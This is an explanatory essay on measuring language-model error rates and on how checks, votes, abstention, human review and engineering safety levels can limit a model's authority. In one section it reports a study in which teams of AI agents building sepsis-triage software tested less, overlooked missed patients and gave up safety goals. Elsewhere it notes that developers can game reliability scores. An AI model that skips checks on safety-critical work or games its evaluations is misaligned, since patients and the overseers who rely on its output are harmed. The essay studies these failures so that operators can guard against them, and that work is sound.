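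If all five chatbots answered every question every day, the ten weeks would yield 7,700 answers. Staff judged the answers on accuracy, transparency about sources and doubts, up-to-date information, consistency, and balance on democratic questions. To count as consistent, a chatbot had to give materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive questions. But Full Fact found chatbots presenting outdated rules or figures as current. Several also described a rule as applying to the whole United Kingdom when it applied only in one part, such as England or Scotland. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in "a handful of cases", and in one of these the chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

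The report's title emphasizes the answers that changed, but the other errors may matter more to someone who needs to know their rights. If a chatbot consistently gives a Scottish user the English rule, asking again won't get them the right one.

Repeating a test every day is a good way to find intermittent errors. Someone who tests daily for ten weeks has about an even chance of seeing an error that occurs on only one day in 100.

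The cause of a change is harder to identify. Between Sunday and Monday, the chatbot may have picked different tokens at random, its maker may have updated the model, or, if it searches the web, it may have found a different page. Full Fact could separate random variation from the other causes by asking each question several times on the same day. The cause matters to an operator because repeating a question can expose random variation before anyone acts on an answer, whereas an update can change every answer at once.

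It is also unclear how closely such tests match what people see at home. In an earlier trial in 2026, Full Fact reached the models through their APIs, the connections that software developers use, and noted that it couldn't tell which versions people were using in the apps. Google responded that the Gemini website consistently debunked the claims in question. Twenty-two questions are also too few to represent everything people ask, and grading free-form answers requires more human judgement than grading yes-or-no labels. So the benchmark can show that current chatbots still make these mistakes and track them over time, but its error rates wouldn't apply to a system that approves refunds.

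### Reversal rates

The operator of such a system is in the best position to measure its errors, because it can count both the decisions and the ones that staff later reverse. But a published reversal rate would not be the error rate, and it would depend on which decisions were counted. As an invented example, suppose a model decides 100,000 refund claims, 1,000 customers appeal, and staff reverse 400 of those decisions. The reversal rate is 40% of appeals but only 0.4% of all decisions. A critic could quote the first figure and the company the second.

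If the staff were right each time, at least 0.4% of the decisions were wrong. The true rate could be much higher, because some customers with a good case don't appeal. They may think the sum is too small or assume the company knows best. Appeals are also very little help in finding fraud the model let through, because almost nobody appeals against a refund they shouldn't have received.

A better method is to have staff decide a random sample of the claims again without seeing the model's answers. If they disagreed with the model on 20 of 1,000 claims and were right each time, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 3%. This would also catch wrong decisions that customers had no reason to report.

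## Whether checks, votes and abstention can contain the errors

A system can make fewer errors than the model inside it. Engineers have long built dependable machines from noisy sensors and faulty programs, and Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, argue that the same methods suit language models. A system can check a model's output, combine it with other information, restrict the model's options or give the case to someone else. Each of these methods needs something besides the model, such as purchase records to check a refund decision against or a clerk to take over the case.

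### Checking plans by rule and by model

Samani and Atkeson's main example comes from a 2023 experiment, whose error rates are now only of historical interest. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) asked GPT-4 to solve 100 puzzles about rearranging blocks into a given pattern. In one version, GPT-4 wrote a single plan for each puzzle. In another, a rule-based program called VAL checked the plan against the rules and the goal and pointed out any error. GPT-4 could then try again, for up to 15 rounds. In a third, GPT-4 did the checking itself.

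| Who checked the plans | Puzzles with a valid plan to carry out | Puzzles with an invalid plan to carry out | Puzzles with no approved plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 60 | – |
| GPT-4 | 54 | 38 | 8 |
| The rule-based validator | 88 | 0 | 12 |

The validator more than doubled the number of valid plans. A robot using it would carry out no invalid plans, and its operator would know which 12 puzzles still needed a solution. When GPT-4 judged the plans instead, 41% of those it approved were invalid, and nothing distinguished them from the valid ones.

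GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid and rejected one of the 55 that were valid. These counts overstate its leniency because they leave out the plans it rejected before retrying. It wrote an average of 3.48 plans per puzzle, or 348 in total, and approved only 92. If nearly all the rejected plans were invalid, it accepted about 13% of the invalid plans it checked. A judge with that error rate has an 88% chance of accepting at least one of 15 bad plans. If an agent can resubmit its work until a fallible judge approves it, the judge will therefore often accept a bad answer.

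Much of the validator's benefit came from identifying which plans were wrong. On 50 of the puzzles, GPT-4 succeeded 74% of the time when the validator only marked each plan as valid or invalid, and 86% of the time when it also described the first error. With so few puzzles, the difference could be due to chance. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), feedback from the validator let GPT-4 repair 82% of 50 failed block-stacking plans and 70% of 50 failed delivery plans. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that self-checking helped a little with block-stacking, though far less than a sound validator did, and made results worse on some other tasks.

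A fallible check can still be worth its cost. Samani and Atkeson point out that rejecting the plans GPT-4 judged invalid, out of the 100 final plans, would have stopped seven invalid plans and one valid one. If each check costs $1 and rejecting a valid plan costs $10, stopping those seven invalid plans costs $110, which is worthwhile only if carrying out an invalid plan would do more than about $16 of damage.

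### What rules and proofs can cover

An independent check like the validator works no matter how often the model is wrong, but it catches only the errors that its rules describe. It can check whether a plan produces the requested stack, but not whether the person asked for the right stack or whether a block will slip. Samani and Atkeson describe similar mechanisms that act later. A filter changes a dangerous command as the robot executes it, and a monitor switches to a backup controller when the system gets close to a limit. The filter works only if it can predict what the machine will do, and the monitor works only if it switches early enough.

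When a model handles refunds, fixed rules can confirm that the order exists, that it hasn't already been refunded and that the refund doesn't exceed the price. Suppose the model gets 2% of its decisions wrong and these rules catch three quarters of the errors. The other errors, which affect 0.5% of decisions, are the hardest to write rules for, such as accepting a false story about a broken vase.

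Formal proof extends what rules can check by showing mathematically that a program has a stated property. It used to take experts years per project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a model's errors matter little in this work because a small program, itself verified, checks every proof and rejects the invalid ones. The model can safely retry without limit because the checker practically never accepts a bad proof.

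A proof guarantees only the property it covers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply to specific test entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of one kind of computer. A refund program that provably never crashes can still pay the wrong person. Making proofs easier to produce will probably help most when an operator can take a decision away from the model. For example, the model could write an ordinary program that applies the refund limits, and a proof could show that the program follows them, but not that a particular refund claim is honest.

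### Votes and shared errors

When there is no rule to apply, an operator can ask several judges and take the majority answer. Suppose three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when two or three of them are:

3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is wrong 0.9% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, however many judges there are. Real panels are usually somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of the items fool every judge, and the judges err independently on the rest, with each still wrong 10% of the time overall. A majority vote of three judges is then wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding more judges can't bring the rate below 5%.

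Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the idea with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program, from the same specification, to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

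The researchers then ran one million random tests and compared the results with those of a 28th, heavily tested program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet on some inputs, eight of the 27 failed together. If the programs had failed independently, the chance of such a case in a million tests would have been below one in ten billion, given the published limits on each program's failure rate. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work separately.

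These shared failures are difficult to prevent or rule out. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop the programs would do little to reduce them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Testers would need about three billion uses without a failure just to show that a single system fails less than once in a billion uses. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are trying to produce many versions again because models can write code cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

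Using different models is only a partial solution, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the three wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Errors overlapped more among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when those came from different companies.

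Some of this agreement can arise without a common flaw in the models. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others. If the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly will also appear to make the same mistake, which may partly explain why accurate models' errors overlap more. For a vote on yes-or-no labels, it matters most how often the models are wrong on the same items. In the tests on tweets and political threats described earlier, the best models were wrong together four to five times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

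Shared errors also distort evaluations in which one model grades another. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. An operator who uses a stronger model to estimate a weaker model's error rate will therefore tend to underestimate it.

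Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Many of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, so the difference isn't all error. But when one firm's model misjudges an applicant, the other 19 rankings can't be relied on as independent checks.

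### A million steps without an error

Voting works very well on some tasks. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to get every move right with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning.

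They sent a separate request for each move. It contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to reply with the next move and the resulting position. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and has only one wrong alternative, the chance of completing s steps without an error is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

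For the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Required lead | Chance of no errors if 0.1% of answers are wrong | Chance of no errors if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real vote) | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 2 votes | 35% | Almost 0% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 votes | Over 99.99% | 98.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a job ten times as long needs at most a few more votes per step. This addresses the problem of errors that build up over long tasks, but it depends on several features of the puzzle.

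The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. They knew in advance how to divide the job into tiny steps. Each step had one right answer, and the software could compare votes by exact match. The model settled each move before the next began, so no mistake could do damage in the meantime.

Above all, the errors were nearly independent. When the researchers ran the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, the model got no step wrong both times. They reduced shared errors further by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

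Even so, a few steps were much harder for the model than the rest, for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Voting reduces variance, but if the model had been biased toward a wrong move on that step, voting would have made the error more likely. A wrong answer that the model gives 60% of the time wins 77% of the time when the vote requires a lead of three.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve this puzzle, but they chose it to study how reliably models follow a plan. Voting should help with similar tasks, such as copying invoice numbers into a form. Deciding whether a claim is suspicious is a different kind of task, because nobody can supply a complete strategy and the model may be wrong about the same claims every time.

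### When to pass a case to a person

A system can also abstain and pass the case to a person. Let q be the chance that the model's answer is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer and D the cost of deferring. Acting costs q · L on average, and deferring costs D, so the system should act only if

q · L < D, or equivalently q < D/L

If a wrong refund decision costs $200 and a clerk's review costs $4, the model should act alone only when its chance of error is below 2%. If a wrong decision costs $2,000, the limit is 0.2%. If the clerk is wrong with probability h, deferring costs D + h · L, where D is the cost of the review and L is the cost of a wrong decision, and the limit rises to D/L + h. With a clerk who is wrong 1% of the time, the limit for the $200 decision is 3%.

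To apply the rule, the system needs a value of q for each case. Calibration alone isn't enough, as an invented example with 1,000 claims shows. The model gets 30 of them wrong, the costs are $200 and $4, and the clerk makes no mistakes. Each confidence score in the table is perfectly calibrated.

| Confidence score | Claims referred to the clerk | Wrong decisions left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
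| Not used | 0 | 30 | $6,000 |
| 97% for every claim | 1,000 | 0 | $4,000 |
| 99% for 800 claims, 89% for the other 200 | 200 | 8 | $2,400 |
| Identifies every error | 30 | 0 | $120 |

In the second row, the score has no discrimination, meaning it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the rule sends every claim to the clerk and the model saves no work. The third row is more realistic, and most of the benefit comes from separating out the risky fifth of the claims. Recent agents have improved more consistently in calibration than in discrimination, so an operator should measure the score's discrimination before relying on abstention.

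### Thresholds with a guarantee, and thresholds from costs

Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a planning system for robots in which a language model proposes several next actions and scores how likely each is to be correct. The developers calibrate a cutoff on example instructions whose correct actions they know. The robot keeps every action that scores above the cutoff. If only one is left, the robot takes it, and otherwise it asks the user to choose.

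This method is called conformal prediction. Suppose the developers have 99 example instructions and want the correct action to meet the cutoff 90% of the time. They set the cutoff at the tenth lowest score that a correct action received in the examples. If a new instruction is drawn from the same source as the examples, the score of its correct action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of falling below the cutoff. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poorly calibrated.

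A model with weak discrimination, though, often scores wrong actions as high as right ones, so several actions pass the cutoff for most instructions and the robot keeps asking the user to choose. The 90% guarantee is also an average over all instructions, including those where the user chooses. Suppose the robot asks about 60% of them and the correct action is always among the choices. All the failures then occur in the 40% where it acts alone, and a quarter of those actions can be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

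Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, instead starts from the cost of each mistake. CATWAY is a gate that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. An operator sets the costs, and Derner's main experiments used these:

| | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

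The gate estimates the probability of each condition and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe. The expected loss is 20(1 − p) for executing it and p + 2(1 − p) for asking. Executing has the lower expected loss only if p is above 18/19, or about 94.7%. Refusing has the lowest if p is below 40%, and between the two limits the robot should ask. The limits change if the operator assigns a different loss to an outcome.

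To estimate the probabilities, CATWAY samples the model's answer ten times and combines the votes with separate scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. Derner fitted this combination on household instructions and then left it unchanged. The tests used three small models and written instructions, with no physical robot. On new household instructions, the average penalty was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler approaches, including one that stated the penalties in the model's prompt. CATWAY's penalty was significantly lower in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 for two other kinds of robot work, and it was never significantly higher. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions, which is compatible with a true execution rate of up to about 2%.

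Derner also tested a gate that used only the ten votes. With two of six model configurations, it never executed a clear instruction. Small models often give the same answer ten times, so the vote doesn't separate easy cases from doubtful ones. If only 93% of the instructions that get ten votes for "clear" are clear and the rest are unsafe, that share is below the 94.7% limit, so the robot asks about all of them.

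This failure made the gate that used only votes safe but almost useless for getting work done on TRUST-NAV, a set of 206 instructions for a household robot from *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026). The gate's cost was 0.49 per instruction with those two configurations, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 for CATWAY. If Derner used the whole set, needless questions about its 95 clear instructions would account for 0.46 of the 0.49.

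Combining several scores into one can also hide a warning. Sobczak and colleagues' gate takes a weighted average of three risk scores. If someone sends the robot to a piano in a home that has none, the missing object might score 0.9 and the other two risks zero. The average would be only 0.36, low enough for the robot to ask a question instead of refusing. They therefore added a separate limit that rejects such an instruction whatever the average.

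### People as reviewers

A person who reviews a model's decisions is another fallible check. If the model is wrong at rate e and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors, errors get through at rate e · (1 − c). The tests of agents and robots described earlier scored the models, not the people who might supervise them, so they don't provide a value for c. An operator shouldn't assume that c is close to 1, and can't infer it from how many answers the reviewer rejects, because that number also depends on how many of the model's answers were wrong.

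The operator can measure c, the share of errors the reviewer catches, by planting known errors among the ordinary cases. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer has to read about 5,000 claims to see 50 real errors, but the operator can plant 50 in a few weeks. If the reviewer catches 45 of them, the estimate of c is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. The planted errors should resemble the model's own, because a reviewer who always notices a missing amount may still miss a plausible but wrong one.

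*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that existing safeguards suit human error. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge or when they are tired, and they often know when they are out of their depth. Schneier and Sanders say that a language model's mistakes are spread almost randomly across subjects, and that the model is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. A reviewer who closely checks only the difficult cases would therefore miss many errors.

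Their essay makes its argument without measurements, and later evidence supports only part of it. On Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of easy questions, the best model's errors were concentrated in a few families of questions, and labelling models often failed on the same texts. Because errors don't always cluster where a person would look, it makes sense for reviewers to check a random sample as well as the cases that seem hard.

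Samani and Atkeson add that a system that stops sampling a model's answers because they have been good can't detect a later decline, for example after an update. The reviewer also needs the power to act on what the sample shows, a power the agency's acting chairman lacked in the humanities grants case.

### Agents that check less in teams

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that this can weaken the checks on the work. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to build software for two tasks. One program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the other had to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, and all nine used the same model.

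The safety score for the first task was the share of sepsis patients the program selected for treatment. For the second, it was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The researchers ran each combination of model and team about 30 times.

| Model | Points lost by the team, sepsis | Points lost by the team, news |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
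| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

The most capable model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a test of a single agent, or of a team on one task, is a poor guide to how a team will do on other tasks.

The lower scores partly reflect which goal the teams gave up, as well as their accuracy, because the agents also had a business goal that conflicted with the safety goal. On the sepsis task, they had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Even an otherwise perfect program that caught 27 of the 28 cases would have cost $1,445 per patient. A team could have scored 100% on safety by giving up the cost goal and treating everybody.

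Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team tended to work on their own pieces. They were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, which was not statistically significant.

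Even the 84% isn't firm evidence of causation. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviors. Another model, which was given the final result of each run, identified the behaviors from the agents' records. Having the result could have biased its findings. It had to support each one with a quotation, which limits that bias but doesn't remove it.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety. This was true whether the reviewers were separate agents, other programmers or the manager. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but not others. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought teams close to the top of the range for single agents,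 including agents whose instructions made them responsible for safety. On the news task, it closed only part of the gap between teams and single agents for Opus 4.6.

All five models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently. Still, an operator could cheaply try the same arrangement on a refund desk by having one agent run the complete process on real claims and letting it stop payments. That agent would need records or rules from outside the team to catch a mistake that the shared model makes every time.

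## How error rates are turned into limits on authority

An operator that knows how often its model is wrong and how many of those errors its checks catch must still decide what the model may do alone. Engineers who protect people from accidents at chemical plants and on railways first decide how often an accident may happen. They then work out how often a safety function may fail, and only after that choose the equipment.

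### Setting the tolerable rate first

The usual standard for this work is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. An overview of the standard by the IEC (2022) gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person about every ten years if nothing guarded against it. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 makes that one death in about 800 years. If the function always prevents the accident when it works, it may fail at most once in 80 demands, a demand being an occasion on which it has to act. In general:

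highest tolerable failure rate per demand = tolerable accidents per year / accidents per year without the safety function

The standard sorts the results into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, gives the limits:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
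| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

According to Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, the rate per demand is for functions that have to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the rate per hour is for those that act more often or continuously. The two columns correspond because a year has almost 10,000 hours. A shutdown that has to work once a year and fails one time in ten will fail about once a decade, and so will a continuous function that fails once in 100,000 hours.

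A language model that makes 1,000 decisions an hour is in continuous use, although its published error rate is usually per answer and so looks like a rate per demand. If the model is wrong once in 10,000 decisions and each mistake is dangerous, it causes a dangerous failure every ten hours on average, which is 10,000 times as often as even SIL 1 allows.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve, and Fowler stresses that it isn't a property of any component. Putting a very accurate model in a shutdown system therefore isn't enough to make it SIL 2. The level also sets how rigorously engineers must design, build and maintain the system, because a low failure count alone doesn't give enough confidence.

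Fowler distinguishes two ways a safety function can fail. It may fail to act when it should, which leaves the original danger in place, or it may act at the wrong time, which can create a new one. These failures correspond roughly to false negatives and false positives. If closing a valve at the wrong moment could burst a pipe upstream, false alarms count toward the dangerous failure rate too.

### One in a billion

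The best-known target is in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues' survey of safety-critical industries. The FAA's guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, uses an average probability per flight hour.

The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people and divides the goal equally among them, so each may occur at most once in a billion hours. A company that gives a model many kinds of authority could divide its tolerable losses in the same way, since ten kinds of mistake that are each just acceptable may add up to an unacceptable total.

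Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a limit as strict as one in a billion is reasonable for a fleet of aircraft. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a failure condition with that rate has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once. The requirement excluded software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable where engineers put numbers on every other risk. But they also concluded that nobody could show that complex software met the target.

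### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the others. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the chance of at least one failure in n trials as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

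(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in 300 representative trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. Supporting a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so an operator who sees one failure in 300 trials can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.6%.

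Good systems can also fail the test. A model that is wrong once in 1,000 cases has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 trials. To have a 95% chance of making none, it would have to be wrong only about once in 5,800 cases.

An operator must also fix the number of trials in advance. If it restarts the count after every mistake and waits for 300 correct answers in a row, any model that is usually right will pass eventually. A model with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance on each attempt and would need about 20 attempts on average.

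For the safety integrity levels, the rule gives the amount of failure-free evidence that would put a function just inside each one:

| Level | Clean demands | Clean hours of operation, in years |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 34,000 |

Testing a system against aviation's target would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but they thought fault-tolerant systems would usually be too expensive to test more than ten at a time. With ten copies, the first failure would still take an average of 114,000 years to appear.

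Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by another route. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run without failure for t₀ hours, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only an even chance of another thousand. The observer can be more confident only by starting with good reasons to trust the program, and Littlewood and Strigini found the usual reasons weak. For example, if a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives an 11/12 chance that the next will succeed. The remaining chance of failure, about 8%, is far too high to support a claim that the chance is one in a billion. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

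Engineers can test a physical structure beyond its normal conditions. A beam that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal load. Software can pass a hard test and still fail an easier one, so an operator can't infer from a language model's success on hard claims that it will get simple ones right.

### When fast testing helps

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that make decisions rarely but can be tested quickly. Showing a one-in-a-billion failure rate takes over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives one input a month if each test takes a tenth of a second. They gave the exception little weight because flight controls aren't systems of this kind.

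A refund desk can run many copies of a language model at once and replay a year of old claims in an afternoon. Generating 30,000 answers is cheap, but checking them may be expensive. If a clerk's review costs $4, as in the earlier example, checking them all costs $120,000. If the clerks are wrong on one claim in 1,000, they will report about 30 errors even if the model made none.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Testing a model on thirty thousand ordinary claims reveals little about how it would handle a new kind of fraud. For an event that has never happened at a plant, the test depends on somebody's guess about what the event would look like. Testing can therefore realistically show that a model makes fewer than one error in 1,000 when sorting routine documents, but testing it on as many simulated emergencies would give much weaker evidence of its error rate in real ones.

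*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but also acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

### Why an update restarts the count

Littlewood and Strigini warned that fixing a fault found in testing may make a program worse, with no limit on how much worse. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the new version for a long time without a failure. They also described diminishing returns from testing and fixing. After 40 failures of one command-and-control system, the total test time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures it was 70 times the average, because the remaining faults caused failures more and more rarely.

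Updating a language model can change far more than fixing a single bug does, because new training may alter the model's answer to any question. Pan and colleagues say that evidence of reliability has to come from the exact configuration in use. They want operators to record any change to the prompt, model, tools or workflow and retest whatever it may have affected. Samani and Atkeson would also re-estimate reliability after a move to a different machine.

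Replacing a model restarts the count of checked cases, which limits how low an error rate an operator can demonstrate. Suppose a refund desk checks 100 random claims a week and its supplier replaces the model every 13 weeks. The desk will have checked 1,300 claims before each replacement, so even if the model makes no mistakes, the desk can't show that the model's error rate is below about 0.23%. To show a lower rate, it has to check more claims or keep the same version for longer.

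The claims a model receives can change even when the model version doesn't. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict one site's failure rate from another's. Similarly, a refund model may do well until customers learn which stories get refunds. Old results are still a reason to expect a similar model to do well on similar cases, but an operator shouldn't add them to the new count as if nothing had changed.

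### What governments have said

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power stations. Agencies from seven countries, led by the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), published the guidance in December 2025 (NSA, 2025).

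Its main reason is that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. Language models can also invent plausible information, and operators who believe it may damage equipment or create unsafe conditions. The guidance raises several other problems:

- Models can become less accurate when the process or its data change.
- They may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing.
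- Engineers may be unable to explain a wrong decision well enough to correct it.
- Operators may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, or overlook a danger because the AI did.

The guidance allows AI in plants. It describes small predictive models that detect anomalies inside a local controller, and others that look for early signs of equipment failure or recommend actions to operators. It places language models mostly in the business network, where they can work on data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer systems that send data out of the plant without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. Where AI controls equipment, they want people in the loop, safe limits, and a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual control.

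The agencies give no error rate at which their advice would change. The guidance also predates the strongest models of late 2026, which make fewer mistakes. But only part of the argument depends on the error rate, because a more accurate model can still be too slow, and its next update still requires new evidence.

Articles 14 and 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set requirements for systems the Act classes as high-risk, but they don't set a maximum error rate. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance over the system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

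The EU AI Act's high-risk uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so a model that shuts a gas valve could be covered. A model that sorts a shop's emails or decides its refunds normally wouldn't be. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied its duties for high-risk AI to listed uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so operators should check the Act's current text.

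### Four views on what a model may do

The agencies say that language models should not be used in safety functions at all. This rule is easy to follow and doesn't depend on a disputed measurement, but failure rates alone can't justify it at every safety integrity level. SIL 1 allows up to one failure in ten demands, and the HSE typically assumes that a human operator will fail to take the right action one time in ten, or one in 100 with exceptional care. A good model could probably fail less than one time in ten on many tasks. The stronger reasons for excluding models are that nobody can be sure the tests were representative and that simpler equipment is often good enough.

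Excluding models from safety functions also does not address the harm they do elsewhere. The cancelled humanities grants and the wrongly trained immigration officers, for example, involved no safety function in the engineering sense.

Rabanser and colleagues propose instead that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy and can be lower where a person reviews the work. They suggest that companies require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot into real use. They warn that developers can game such scores and that companies may treat a good score as sufficient when it is only necessary.

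The principle that more autonomy requires more reliability is sound, but it leaves out how much harm a mistake could do. An unattended model that sorts newsletters needs less reliability than one that advises a plant operator during an emergency, although it has more autonomy. The principle also depends on human reviewers catching mistakes, and the HSE's figures are a reason for caution about that. The required reliability should therefore depend on the harm a mistake could do and the chance that someone will stop it in time.

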